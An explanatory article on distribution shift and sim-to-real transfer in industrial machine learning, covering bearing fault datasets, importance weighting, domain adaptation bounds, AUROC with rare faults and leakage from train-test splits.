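# Sim-to-real transfer and distribution shift from idealised training data in scientific and industrial machine learning

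## What idealised training data is and how it differs from working conditions

Idealised training data leave out noise, faults, failures or human corrections that are present when the model is used. Training data in laboratories and factories are often idealised because engineers generate them in a simulator, record them from parts they damaged on purpose, strip the noise from sensor logs, or collect them from published experiments that worked. The best-known setting for this mismatch is sim-to-real transfer, where a model trained wholly or partly in a simulator is used on a real system.

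Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center* offers vibration recordings from healthy and damaged bearings. The university's *Apparatus & Procedures* page describes a test stand with a two-horsepower motor, a torque sensor and a dynamometer that supplies the load. The experimenters used electric sparks to cut a single fault into each test bearing, between 7 and 40 thousandths of an inch across, and recorded the vibration with accelerometers on the motor housing. A manufacturer might train a detector for damaged bearings on recordings like these and install it on a pump that has run for fifteen years. The pump could have loose mountings, a gearbox alongside that shakes the housing, and an accelerometer that has drifted, so that the same movement gives a lower reading each month.

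The pump's bearing eventually fails through wear, which roughens a long stretch of the track the balls run in. As Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues explain in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems*, a small pit produces a shock each time a ball rolls over it, and the shocks recur at a characteristic frequency. Wear and corrosion instead produce vibration across a broad band of frequencies, which is often hard to separate from the noise. A detector that learned to find regular shocks may therefore miss this kind of damage.

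### Training, test and deployment data

In the bearing case, each example pairs an input x, a stretch of vibration signal, with an outcome y, or label, which is "healthy" or "faulty". Training data are the pairs an algorithm uses to set the model's parameters. Test data are pairs the developer holds back to count the model's errors on examples it was not trained on. Deployment data are the inputs the model receives in use. They usually come without labels, because nobody knows whether a pump's bearing is sound until a fitter inspects it.

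What the owner of the pump cares about is the average error in use. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write it as

R(f) = E[ L(y, f(x)) ], with (x, y) drawn from P*

where f is the model, L is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the truth is y, and P* is the probability distribution of the cases met in deployment. A test score is the same penalty averaged over the held-back examples. It estimates R(f) only if those examples resemble draws from P*. If training and test recordings both come from the rig, the score describes the rig, however carefully the developer kept the two sets apart. Repeating the split many times gives a steadier number for the wrong quantity.

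### Four sources of idealisation

A simulator is a program that computes how a physical system would behave, and developers use it to generate labelled examples cheaply. For example, a walking robot may learn on a simulated floor with the same friction everywhere. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), simulators tend to omit wear, heat, the drop in battery voltage under load, and the bending of parts that they model as rigid. Many simulators add simple sensor noise with fixed variance, whereas real noise depends on the state of the machine and is correlated over time.

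The reality gap is the set of differences between a simulator and the real system that reduce a transferred model's performance. In robotics that model is usually a policy, which maps what a robot or controller observes to the action it takes. Aljalbout and colleagues measure the loss in performance separately, as the performance gap |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is policy π's expected total reward in each environment, with later rewards counting for less. A policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting an error in the simulator's physics. But a simulator need not be exact, because a policy that tolerates the differences will still transfer. Developers can try to build this tolerance by randomly varying the simulator's settings (domain randomisation) or by mixing real data into the training set (co-training).

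Staged faults on a test rig are physical damage made under controlled conditions. In the gearbox experiments in *Asymmetric Adaptation-based Real-time Fault Diagnosis Under Transitional Operating Conditions* (2026), for example, a laser etched every fault to an accuracy of 0.01 mm, and the laboratory's temperature varied by no more than 2°C. Staging faults is useful because real ones can be too rare to train a classifier on, and because machined damage, as Lessmeier and colleagues note, is precise and easy to reproduce. However, they doubt that it corresponds well to real bearing damage, because its edges are abrupt and sharp.

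A plant's archive can clean and filter sensor logs long before a data scientist sees them. To save space, it discards readings that it can later redraw by interpolation. *Exception Compression and their Impacts On PI System Performance* (Bregenzer, 2023), a presentation from the archive vendor AVEVA, describes the aim as filtering out instrument and process noise while keeping significant changes. An engineer sets what counts as significant by entering the smallest change worth recording, and the archive stores anything smaller as a flat line (Control Global, *when real time data that isnt real*). If the limit is one bar and a valve's pressure flutters by half a bar for a week before the valve sticks, the archive shows a flat line for that week.

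In *AI learns from the wrong data*, haridutt draws on experience with offshore wells to criticise companies for filtering out pressure spikes, correcting sensor drift and smoothing transients to make dashboards readable. This is an opinion without supporting measurements, and some cleaning is clearly right, because a spike from a loose cable carries no information about the well. It also matters whether the live data pass through the same filter. If they do, training and deployment match, though both lack the removed detail. Otherwise, the model learns from smooth signals and then has to work on rough ones.

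The last source of this gap is the reporting of only successful experiments. If a chemist tries twenty reactions and publishes the six that worked, a model trained on the literature has no data on the other fourteen. The gap remains even if every published value is correct.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use. Let P(x, y) be the joint distribution, the probability of meeting input x together with outcome y. It factors in two ways:

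P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The standard definitions of distribution shift, such as those in the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* from Dive into Deep Learning, each let one factor change. The names for these shifts vary a good deal, and real changes can affect several factors at once.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(x), while the relation P(y | x) stays the same. One example comes from virtual metrology in semiconductor plants, which estimates a wafer's quality measurements from the sensor signals of the machine that processed it. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows sensor traces rising gradually in real production data. This drift is covariate shift if a given trace still implies the same film thickness.

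Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x | y), stays the same. If a developer stages seven kinds of damage and records each as often as the healthy state, seven out of eight examples in the data set show a faulty machine, while nearly all machines in the plant are healthy. When outcomes are measurements instead of classes, the whole distribution of values can move. Choi and colleagues also report this kind of shift, with the quality values of their wafers drifting upwards from month to month.

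Both P(x) and P(y) change in the same wafers, so this could be covariate shift or label shift. It may be impossible to tell which without labels from the new conditions; *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two. Knowing the direction of causation helps. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends assuming covariate shift where x causes y, and label shift where y causes x. Furnace settings affect the quality of steel, so a change in settings suggests covariate shift. Bearing damage causes vibration, so a change in how often bearings fail suggests label shift.

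Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) itself, so the same input now goes with a different outcome. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2024) describes an example from ships. A model predicts the temperature of a motor's windings from power, speed, torque and cooling conditions, and an alarm sounds when the measured temperature stays well above the prediction. On several ships, maintenance altered the cooling. In one motor, the difference between measured and predicted temperature changed from around zero to about −7. An overheating winding would then have to warm by about 7 just to bring the difference back to zero, an effect the paper calls "blinding". If the maintenance had made the cooling worse, it would have caused false alarms.

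The drifting accelerometer on the old pump changes P(x), which is how *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) treats sensor degradation, but it also changes P(y | x). If the sensor now reads a fifth too low, a given reading corresponds to a stronger vibration than it used to, and probably to a worse bearing.

A shift can also occur without a fault. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated data from a cold-rolling mill, where a switch to a different steel product changes the sensor signals much as a breakdown would. A detector that treats every change as a failure stops production unnecessarily, while a model that adapts to every change may adjust to a deteriorating bearing as though it were a new product.

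### Yield and the five uses of a failure signal

"Yield" has different meanings in manufacturing and chemistry. Production yield is the percentage of manufactured units that pass. If 940 of 1,000 chips pass, the yield is 94%, and the 6% that the plant scraps or reworks is the yield loss. Reaction yield is the amount of product a chemical reaction gives, as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. If the starting materials could have made 10 grams and the reaction gives 6, the yield is 60%. A reaction yield of zero can be a single failed experiment, whereas a production yield of zero means the whole run failed. A drug plant can have losses of both kinds, such as a consistent reaction yield of 85% and a production yield of 95% because it throws away one batch in twenty for contamination.

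Failure signals include scrap counts, failed reactions and interventions, in which a human operator corrects or takes over from a machine or policy during operation. A team's claim that it "included" such signals in training can mean five different things.

| Use | Role of the failure signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The model reads it when making a prediction | Last week's scrap rate feeds a forecast of today's |
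| Label | The model learns to predict it | Sensor signals go in, "pass" or "scrap" comes out |
| Reward or weight | It changes how much an action or example counts | A controller loses a point for each intervention |
| Filter | It determines which examples the team removes | A robotics team deletes every attempt that an operator had to rescue |
| Test material only | It stays out of training and serves to check the finished model | A detector learns from normal operation and then faces known faults |

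Evidence that one use of failure records works does not show that another does. Using them to filter failures out of the training data makes the data more idealised, so a team could truthfully report that it used its failure records even though it trained only on successes. Tveten and Stakkeland, at the other end of the table, train on ordinary operating data because known faults are extremely rare, and they insert simulated overheating only to test the detector.

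Developers most often mix up these uses of data by overlooking when each value becomes available. Suppose a plant forecasts at six in the morning how much of the day's batch it will scrap, and counts the scrap at two in the afternoon. The count is a good label but cannot be an input, because it does not exist at six. A historical table lists it beside the data that was available at six, so a careless developer can feed the count (or something computed from it, such as the day's rework hours) to the model and obtain superb test scores. This is data leakage, in which training and test data share information that would not be available in use and that inflates test scores. *bioLeak* (2026) gives later measurements and after-the-event summaries as the most direct examples of leakage from the future. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) points out that nobody can deploy a model whose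 crucial inputs will be missing when it runs.

Past measurements, such as yesterday's count, are legitimate inputs. Choi and colleagues predict each wafer's quality using only its own sensor signals and the signals and measured results of earlier wafers. Their protocol assumes that the true value becomes available once the prediction is made. They note that plants typically measure only a sample of wafers, so the usable history on a real line may have more gaps.

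Labels can also be wrong because they depend on someone recording what happened. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) draws on operator records, machine fault codes and maintenance records, and requires confirmation from two of the three, but still warns that unrecorded faults and unlogged interventions can create label noise. If an operator hears a noisy bearing, greases it and logs nothing, the data contain an unusual vibration signal labelled "healthy".

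### AUROC

Most fault detectors output a score, and an engineer picks the threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of faulty cases caught against the share of healthy cases that trigger an alarm at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve. AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random faulty case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two faulty machines score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the faulty machine scores higher in five of the six faulty-healthy pairs, and AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

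Specialists disagree about using AUROC when faults are rare. If a machine runs for 10,000 healthy hours and 10 faulty ones, a threshold that catches 9 of the 10 faulty hours and sets off an alarm in 2% of the healthy ones produces 200 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 23 is real, yet the ROC curve looks excellent. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUROC deceptive in such conditions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that there are no grounds for calling it misleading, because it measures how well the scores separate the two groups, and the consequences of errors are a different question. The second paper seems right about what AUROC means, but a plant manager still needs to know the number of false alarms, which AUROC does not provide.

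The same property means that AUROC does not detect some kinds of shift. It depends only on how the scores are distributed within each class, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged, even if faults go from half the cases to one in a thousand. It also depends only on the order of the scores. If altered cooling lowers every score on a ship by seven, the order among the new readings stays the same and so does the AUROC, but an alarm threshold set before the maintenance job now misses faults it used to catch.

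## What theory says about learning from data that leaves cases out

Theorists call the distribution that the training data come from the "source" and the distribution the model is used on the "target". A developer usually has many labelled source examples, some unlabelled target examples and few or no target labels. The main question is how far a low error on the source limits the error on the target.

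### Importance weighting

Sometimes the training data contain every kind of case met in use, only in the wrong proportions. A developer can then correct the proportions by making some examples count more than others, which is called importance weighting. Let p_S and p_T be the source and target densities. Multiplying and dividing by p_S turns the error in use into an average over source cases:

R(f) = E_T[ L(y, f(x)) ] = E_S[ w(x, y) L(y, f(x)) ], with w(x, y) = p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y)

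Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, derive this for covariate shift, where w depends only on the inputs and a developer can estimate it from unlabelled data. Under label shift, P(x | y) cancels and w is the ratio of the class frequencies.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 recordings from routine inspections, 10 of which (1%) show a faulty bearing. The detector will be used on machines that fitters already suspect, 20% of which are faulty. If faulty bearings produce the same signals in both groups, each faulty recording gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20 and each healthy one 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. The weights still add up to 1,000, but the faulty recordings account for 200 of that instead of 10.

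The price is a less reliable average, because a few recordings dominate it. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (10 × 20² + 990 × 0.81²) ≈ 215

So the 1,000 weighted recordings are worth roughly 215 taken directly from suspect machines. Even this overstates their value, because 215 recordings from suspect machines would include about 43 faults and the plant has only ten. If a fitter mislabelled one of those ten, the mistake counts twenty times.

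Maia Polo and Vicente use the effective sample size to limit how far the true error can exceed the weighted training error. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of n_eff/n, so it is a little over twice as loose here as without a shift. They also prove that, in the limit of large samples, adding input features can never raise the effective sample size and may lower it, and they recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. Their advice seems sensible for a vibration signal with hundreds of frequency bands, as long as the developer keeps the band that shows the fault.

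Weighting can also do harm. In simulations in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), a model trained on unweighted source data could beat weighted ones even when the experimenters knew the true weights. This can happen because, under covariate shift, a flexible model can learn the relation between x and y without weights, and a few very large weights mostly add noise.

Recent theory has concentrated on these large weights and on the error in estimating them. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) truncates an intermediate estimate of the weights before using them, and proves that the model's error then falls at an optimal or near-optimal rate as data accumulate. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) gives comparable guarantees for continuous outcomes, such as film thickness on a wafer, but when the weights are poorly estimated,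 the estimation error limits the model's accuracy. Because such guarantees describe only how fast the error shrinks, a plant cannot use them to determine whether 1,000 recordings are enough.

### Cases with no training examples

Now suppose that corrosion accounts for 5% of the cases on suspect machines and that none of the 1,000 recordings shows it. Its weight would be 0.05/0, which is undefined, and reweighting the other recordings cannot provide an example of corrosion.

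Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted error is then too low for every possible model, by exactly the penalty the model incurs on the missing cases. If the detector misses all the corrosion, its true error rate is five percentage points higher than the weighted figure, and nothing in the training data shows this. Fang and colleagues add that the usual statistical tests for shift do not help much, because they detect that two distributions differ but not whether cases are missing or merely rare.

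*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which the source data come only from the upper-left and lower-right quadrants of a square, and the target data only from the other two. Two rules can agree on every source point and disagree on every target point, so no algorithm can tell from the source labels which rule is right. The developer needs an assumption from outside the data, which physics can sometimes supply. For example, an engineer who knows how corrosion changes vibration can simulate the change, and the detector's accuracy will then depend on the accuracy of that knowledge.

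Fang and colleagues propose using a few labelled target examples. Their method separates the examples that resemble the training data from those that do not. It uses the familiar ones to estimate weights and adds the unfamiliar ones directly to the training set. They illustrate it on a two-by-two grid of squares, with training data only in the left half and one labelled target point in each square. Ordinary weighting worked with one arrangement of the classes and failed completely with another, whereas the new method did well with both. Training on the four points alone did poorly. This is a toy problem, and the four points happened to include every kind of missing case. Plant operators cannot count on that when the missing faults are rare.

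### Fault frequency and false alarms

Faults are usually much more common on a test rig than in the plant, so detectors trained on staged faults have the opposite problem to the plant with ten faulty recordings. Suppose a detector catches 95% of faulty bearings and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy ones, and 0.5% of the plant's bearings are faulty. Out of 10,000 bearings, 50 are faulty, and the detector catches 47.5 of them on average. It also raises about 497.5 false alarms on the 9,950 healthy ones, so only about 9% of its 545 alarms are true. On a rig where half the bearings are faulty, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

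The general formula, with π for the share of faulty cases, s for the sensitivity and a for the false-alarm rate, is

share of alarms that are true = πs / (πs + (1 − π)a)

Pure label shift changes only the fault rate π, not the sensitivity s or the false-alarm rate a. A developer who knows the plant's fault rate can therefore calculate the expected number of false alarms before installing anything. For half the alarms to be true at the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.48%. Raising the alarm threshold enough to achieve that would reduce sensitivity somewhat.

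Checking a false-alarm rate that low takes many healthy recordings. With 200, a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.5%. Most of a plant's recordings are healthy, and they also capture the loose mountings and noisy gearboxes that a rig lacks. This part of the mismatch is therefore easy to fix with healthy plant recordings, and collecting more staged faults would not fix it.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

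Importance weighting needs overlap between the two distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the target error that does not need overlap, and does not assume that the same labelling rule holds in both places. For every two-class model h in a class H, with high probability,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D(S, T) + λ + a sampling term

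The source error ε_S(h) is the share of source cases that the model gets wrong. A developer can estimate it from held-back training data.

D(S, T) is a distance between the source and target inputs, and it depends on the class of models, H. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of the source inputs and some fraction of the target inputs. D is twice the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of models. If the rig and the pump differ only in ways that no model in H can detect, the distance is zero.

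Ben-David and colleagues estimate a distance of this kind without labels by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimated distance is zero. If it errs on 10% of each set, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. Apart from sampling error, the true D can only be larger, so half of it is at least 0.8. At best, the theory would then guarantee that a detector with 3% error on the rig has no more than 83% error in the plant, which is useless because tossing a coin gives 50%. The classifier might also have separated the two sets by a harmless difference, such as the hum of the plant's power supply.

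The term λ is the smallest combined error, source plus target, that any single model in H can achieve. It is small if one rule works in both places. Suppose regular shocks on the rig always mean a pitted bearing, while in the plant they usually come from a healthy gearbox. A model whose only input is the shocks must be wrong in one place or the other, so λ is large and no amount of rig data will help.

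Nobody can estimate λ without target labels, because it includes an error rate on the target. Unlabelled plant recordings show that shocks occur there, but not whether they mean damage. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to measure λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model. In their experiments, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, they judged λ to be negligible because words of praise and complaint are much the same for every product. An engineer can make a similar argument about bearings, but it would rest on knowledge of the machines rather than a measurement of λ.

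The sampling term accounts for error in estimating the distance from a limited number of inputs. It shrinks as the samples grow and increases with the class's VC dimension, a measure of complexity defined as the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. A richer class may lower λ because it is more likely to contain a model that works in both domains, but it raises the sampling term and can also increase the distance.

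### Aligning features

The bound suggests transforming the inputs until source and target look alike, then training on the transformed source data. Domain-adversarial training does this with two networks. One turns each input into features, and the other learns to tell source features from target features. Training adjusts the first network so that the second fails. This drives the distance between source and target towards zero and needs no target labels.

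Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that aligning the features can raise the target error. Suppose half the bearings on the rig are faulty, but only 0.5% of those in the plant are. If the alignment is perfect, the features have the same distribution in both places, so the detector raises alarms at the same rate in both. A detector that is perfect on the rig raises an alarm for half the bearings there, so it also raises alarms for 500 out of every 1,000 in the plant. Only 5 of those 1,000 bearings are faulty, so at least 495 of the alarms are false. The unaligned detector with the 5% false-alarm rate would have raised about 50 false alarms.

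Their theorem covers any method of this type:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

Here d_JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Y is the labels and Z the features, and the theorem applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. When the class frequencies differ, aligning the features more closely raises the smallest possible combined error. The formula gives a rather weak lower limit on that error. For the bearing example the limit is about 0.15, while counting the alarms gives 0.495. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is not the tightest possible.

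Equal class frequencies do not make alignment safe either. In another of their examples, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 above −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 below 1½. The rule "class 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect for both. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 and match exactly, but the upper half is then class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target. Every rule now has a combined error of exactly 1, so a model with no error on the source is wrong on every target case. In the bound, alignment has reduced D to zero and raised λ from 0 to 1, but the developer can observe only the change in D.

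Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training on three sets of digit images whose class frequencies differ. In the four transfers they plot, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, although the decline could also come from the kind of collision in the one-dimensional example. Either way, a developer without target labels cannot see the decline and so cannot tell when to stop training.

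*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such algorithms "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ. That seems too harsh where the difference is small or the developer can remove it. Zhao and colleagues recommend matching the label frequencies as well. On the rig, that would mean using far fewer faulty examples, or giving them less weight, before aligning. This requires a decent estimate of the plant's fault rate.

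### Attempts at tighter bounds

An error bound of 83% may be correct, but it is too loose to justify trusting a detector. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds and found that 22 contained a term that cannot be estimated without target labels. None of the original papers had computed its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds for neural networks on digit images and X-rays, choosing favourable conditions with overlap and pure covariate shift. All four were vacuous, meaning they allowed an error above 100%.

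Much of the bounds' looseness came from the sampling term, which grows with the distance between the trained network and a starting point. Using part of the data to choose a better starting point and the rest to evaluate the bounds made some of them tight. The tightest bound that a developer could compute used importance weights, so it fails for fault types missing from the training data.

A newer approach uses the developer's own data to estimate the worst plausible error. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the detector on source inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on unlabelled target inputs. Suppose the detector is wrong on 3% of rig recordings, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of rig recordings and 12% of plant recordings. The estimated upper limit on the plant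 error is then 3 + (12 − 1) = 14%, plus an allowance for sampling.

The "almost" refers to an assumption that the correct labels are no worse for the detector than the critic's labels are. This is reasonable, since the correct labels were not chosen to make the detector fail. But the assumption can fail in the situation that idealised data create. If a worn bearing in the plant gives nearly the same signal as a healthy bearing on the rig, the critic cannot label one faulty without doing the same to the other, so it labels both healthy and the limit comes out too low.

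A critic that misses the worst case makes the detector look safer than it is. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that the smooth functions earlier methods used to train the critic can produce the wrong one even with unlimited data. Their replacement found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the image-classification scenarios they tested. Their analysis assumes covariate shift, so it does not cover sensor drift that changes what a reading means.

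Other work from 2026 improves parts of the older theory but does not remove its central difficulty. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) obtains tighter bounds when the variance is small, but still takes the error of the best joint model as given. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) allows source and target to have different classes, which is closer to the case of unrecorded faults. Its bound relies on constants that relate different kinds of error, and checking them would again require target labels.

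### Simulation, reweighting or real labels

If the training data includes every kind of case but in the wrong proportions, the easiest correction is to reweight the data or change the alarm threshold. This requires an estimate of how often each case occurs in use. A low effective sample size is an early sign that the correction relies too heavily on too few examples.

Running the same simulator for longer reduces sampling error but doesn't change the distance or λ. Adding wear, sensor noise or a new fault type to the simulator can reduce both, and theorists have separately studied when randomly varying its settings is enough. Only measurements on the real system can show whether the additions are realistic.

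Real labels reduce the dependence on all of these assumptions, and the theory suggests roughly how many are needed to replace the source data. Ben-David and colleagues considered training on a weighted mixture of source and target errors and derived the weighting that minimises their bound. That weighting ignores the source data, however plentiful, once there are at least V/A² target labels, where V is the VC dimension and A is the total gap between the domains, including λ. With values close to those of their review experiments, V = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 labels. A better simulator that halved the gap would raise it to roughly 12,500, so simulated data would remain useful even with several thousand more real labels.

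These numbers are rough because they come from a loose bound and depend on the unknown λ. The pattern may be more reliable, since the weighting that minimised an approximation to the bound also gave a low test error in the review experiments.

Theory is less clear about what a few labels can do. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a modest number of target labels does not reduce the amount of source data required. The labels start to help only when there are nearly enough to learn from the target alone, and with noisy labels the number needed quadruples each time the permitted error is halved. Yet four labelled points were enough to correct the model in the grid example of Fang and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the first concerns domains chosen by an adversary and the second a simple problem with well-placed labels. Factory problems presumably fall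 somewhere between these cases, but theory does not establish where.

Labels can also be used to measure the error directly, which avoids the loose bounds. If a plant inspects 300 bearings at random and the detector is wrong on 5% of them, the true error rate is probably within about 2.5 percentage points of that. This works for single predictions, but a robot's mistake changes what it sees next, so imitation learning has a separate bound for compounding errors.

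Random inspection is much worse for estimating how many faults the detector misses. With a fault rate of 0.5%, those 300 bearings would include one or two faulty ones, and finding 50 would take about 10,000 inspections. A plant's records may already contain 50 past failures, although operators may have changed some of the outcomes by intervening.

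## Why test scores on clean laboratory data overstate performance

Testing a fault detector on bearings chosen at random from those it will monitor gives a fair estimate of its error rate. Researchers who publish fault detectors usually have only a laboratory data set, so they hold back part of it for testing. The way they divide the data can change the score from nearly useless to perfect.

### Three ways to split the Case Western data

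The Case Western Reserve recordings are the most widely used benchmark for bearing fault diagnosis. Each lasts about ten seconds. The experimenters damaged the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball, using a different bearing for each type and size of fault, and ran each damaged bearing at four motor loads. They recorded the healthy state with only two bearings, one at each end of the motor.

A split by segment cuts every recording into short pieces and assigns them at random to the training and test sets, so a test piece may immediately follow a training piece in the same recording. A split by operating condition might train on recordings made at one load and test on recordings made at other loads. The test recordings are then new, but they come from the same bearings. A split by physical bearing keeps all recordings of a bearing in the same set.

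Each damaged Case Western bearing has only one kind of fault, so a model that recognises the individual bearing, perhaps from the way it was machined or mounted, gets the label right without learning how the fault affects the vibration signal. Only the split by bearing prevents this data leakage.

The right train-test split depends on how the plant will use the detector. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis*, argue for splitting by bearing because maintenance crews replace bearings. Their argument is especially strong for faulty bearings, which fitters normally throw away, so the detector will not monitor them again.

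### Audits of published studies

Most published scores come from train-test splits that leak information between the two sets. Vieira and colleagues cite an audit of papers from 2008 to 2020 in which 40 of the 41 studies using the Case Western data were open to the resulting bias. Another audit covered 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found a rigorous split in only six.

Vieira and colleagues then checked 18 papers from 2025, ten chosen at random from a leading journal and eight from elsewhere. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. Seventeen reported results of at least 97%, including five that reported 100%. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but the practice has clearly continued despite the earlier warnings.

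When several teams repeated such experiments with stricter splits, accuracy fell from near 100% to about 40–60%, according to a summary by Vieira and colleagues. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes two cases. In the first, Hendriks and colleagues used neural networks to distinguish between seven conditions, and accuracy fell from 95% when the data were split by load to 53% when they were split by fault size. In the second, Abburi and colleagues used Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, and saw a smaller fall, from 85.8% to 69.5%.

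These comparisons have two weaknesses, which could bias the stricter scores in opposite directions. Both teams used the same pair of healthy bearings in training and testing, so some leakage remained and the stricter scores may still be too high. But a stricter split leaves fewer bearings to learn from. If a data set has six bearings with a given fault and the developer reserves two for testing, the model learns from four instead of six. Its score could fall because it saw less variety, even if leakage had not inflated the original score.

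### Testing one trained model in several ways

Vieira and colleagues separated the two explanations by training a model once and changing only the test set. Because the training data stay the same, a lack of variety in them cannot explain why the model does better on one test set than another.

Vieira and colleagues used three data sets and a convolutional neural network. The Paderborn data include bearings that wore out in accelerated lifetime tests. They left out the artificially damaged bearings because earlier work had shown that models trained on them transfer poorly to natural damage. For each of 20 splits, they trained the model on recordings from three of the four operating conditions, leaving out the last quarter of each recording. They could then test it on unseen bearings, on bearings from the training set in the fourth condition, or on the parts of the recordings they had left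 out.

The table gives the average AUROC over fault types when the network received the raw vibration signal.

| Data | Unseen bearings | Familiar bearings, new condition | Unused part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 0.873 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Paderborn | 0.543 | 0.869 | 0.986 |
| Case Western | 0.632 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the Paderborn data, the model was barely better than chance on bearings absent from the training data, but it scored 0.869 on bearings it had been trained on when they ran at a new load or speed. Training on the same bearings evidently raised the score much more than the new operating condition lowered it.

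The Ottawa gap is much smaller, probably because of the test's design. The University of Ottawa recorded each bearing when it was healthy, weakly faulty and strongly faulty, so knowing which bearing a recording came from is not enough to determine its label. The "new condition" was the strong fault, and at most a third of the test recordings came from bearings that were also in the training data.

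The Case Western result is the most extreme but also the hardest to interpret. Each model learned from three recordings, one per fault type, and then identified the faults in the same three bearings perfectly at other loads. However, the unseen bearings also had faults of a different size, which may explain part of the drop to 0.632. Vieira and colleagues examined one of these models and found that its most influential features took similar values for all recordings of the same bearing, but inconsistent values for other bearings with the same fault. This supports the view that the model had mostly memorised bearings.

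### Results on unseen bearings

The fixed-model experiment used deliberately basic training settings, so Vieira and colleagues ran a separate evaluation to see how well a properly tuned detector does on new bearings. They used 100 splits by bearing and added a fourth data set, from Hanoi University of Science and Technology. They compared the neural network with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The forest's inputs were features chosen by engineers, such as the strength of the vibration at each characteristic fault frequency.

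| Data | Bearings | Best neural network (AUROC) | Random forest (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 20 | 0.931 | 0.856 |
| Paderborn | 17 | 0.796 | 0.698 |
| Case Western | 20 | 0.745 | 0.851 |
| Hanoi | 33 | 0.769 | 0.805 |

These detectors have learned something about faults, but they score far below the near-perfect results in the literature. The Paderborn figure had a standard deviation of 0.13 between splits, so it depended heavily on which bearings were in the test set.

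With thresholds set to catch 90% of each fault type, the Ottawa detector raised false alarms for each of inner-ring, outer-ring and ball faults on 7–9% of signals without that fault. For faults in the cage that spaces the balls, the rate was 46%. On the Paderborn data, the rates were 24% for inner-ring faults and 60% for outer-ring faults. In a plant where faults are rare, nearly all alarms would be false.

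Leakage can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. On the Case Western data, the random forest beat the neural network by a wide margin on unseen bearings, but a developer who saw the network score 1.000 on the leaky test would have had little reason to try an alternative. Vieira and colleagues reproduced the effect with simulated bearings, each with three features that indicated a fault and one that only identified the bearing. The best possible accuracy from the fault features was 90.3%. Logistic regression exceeded this on bearings from the training set because it had memorised them, so it appeared better than a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree did better when the models were trained on at least four bearings.

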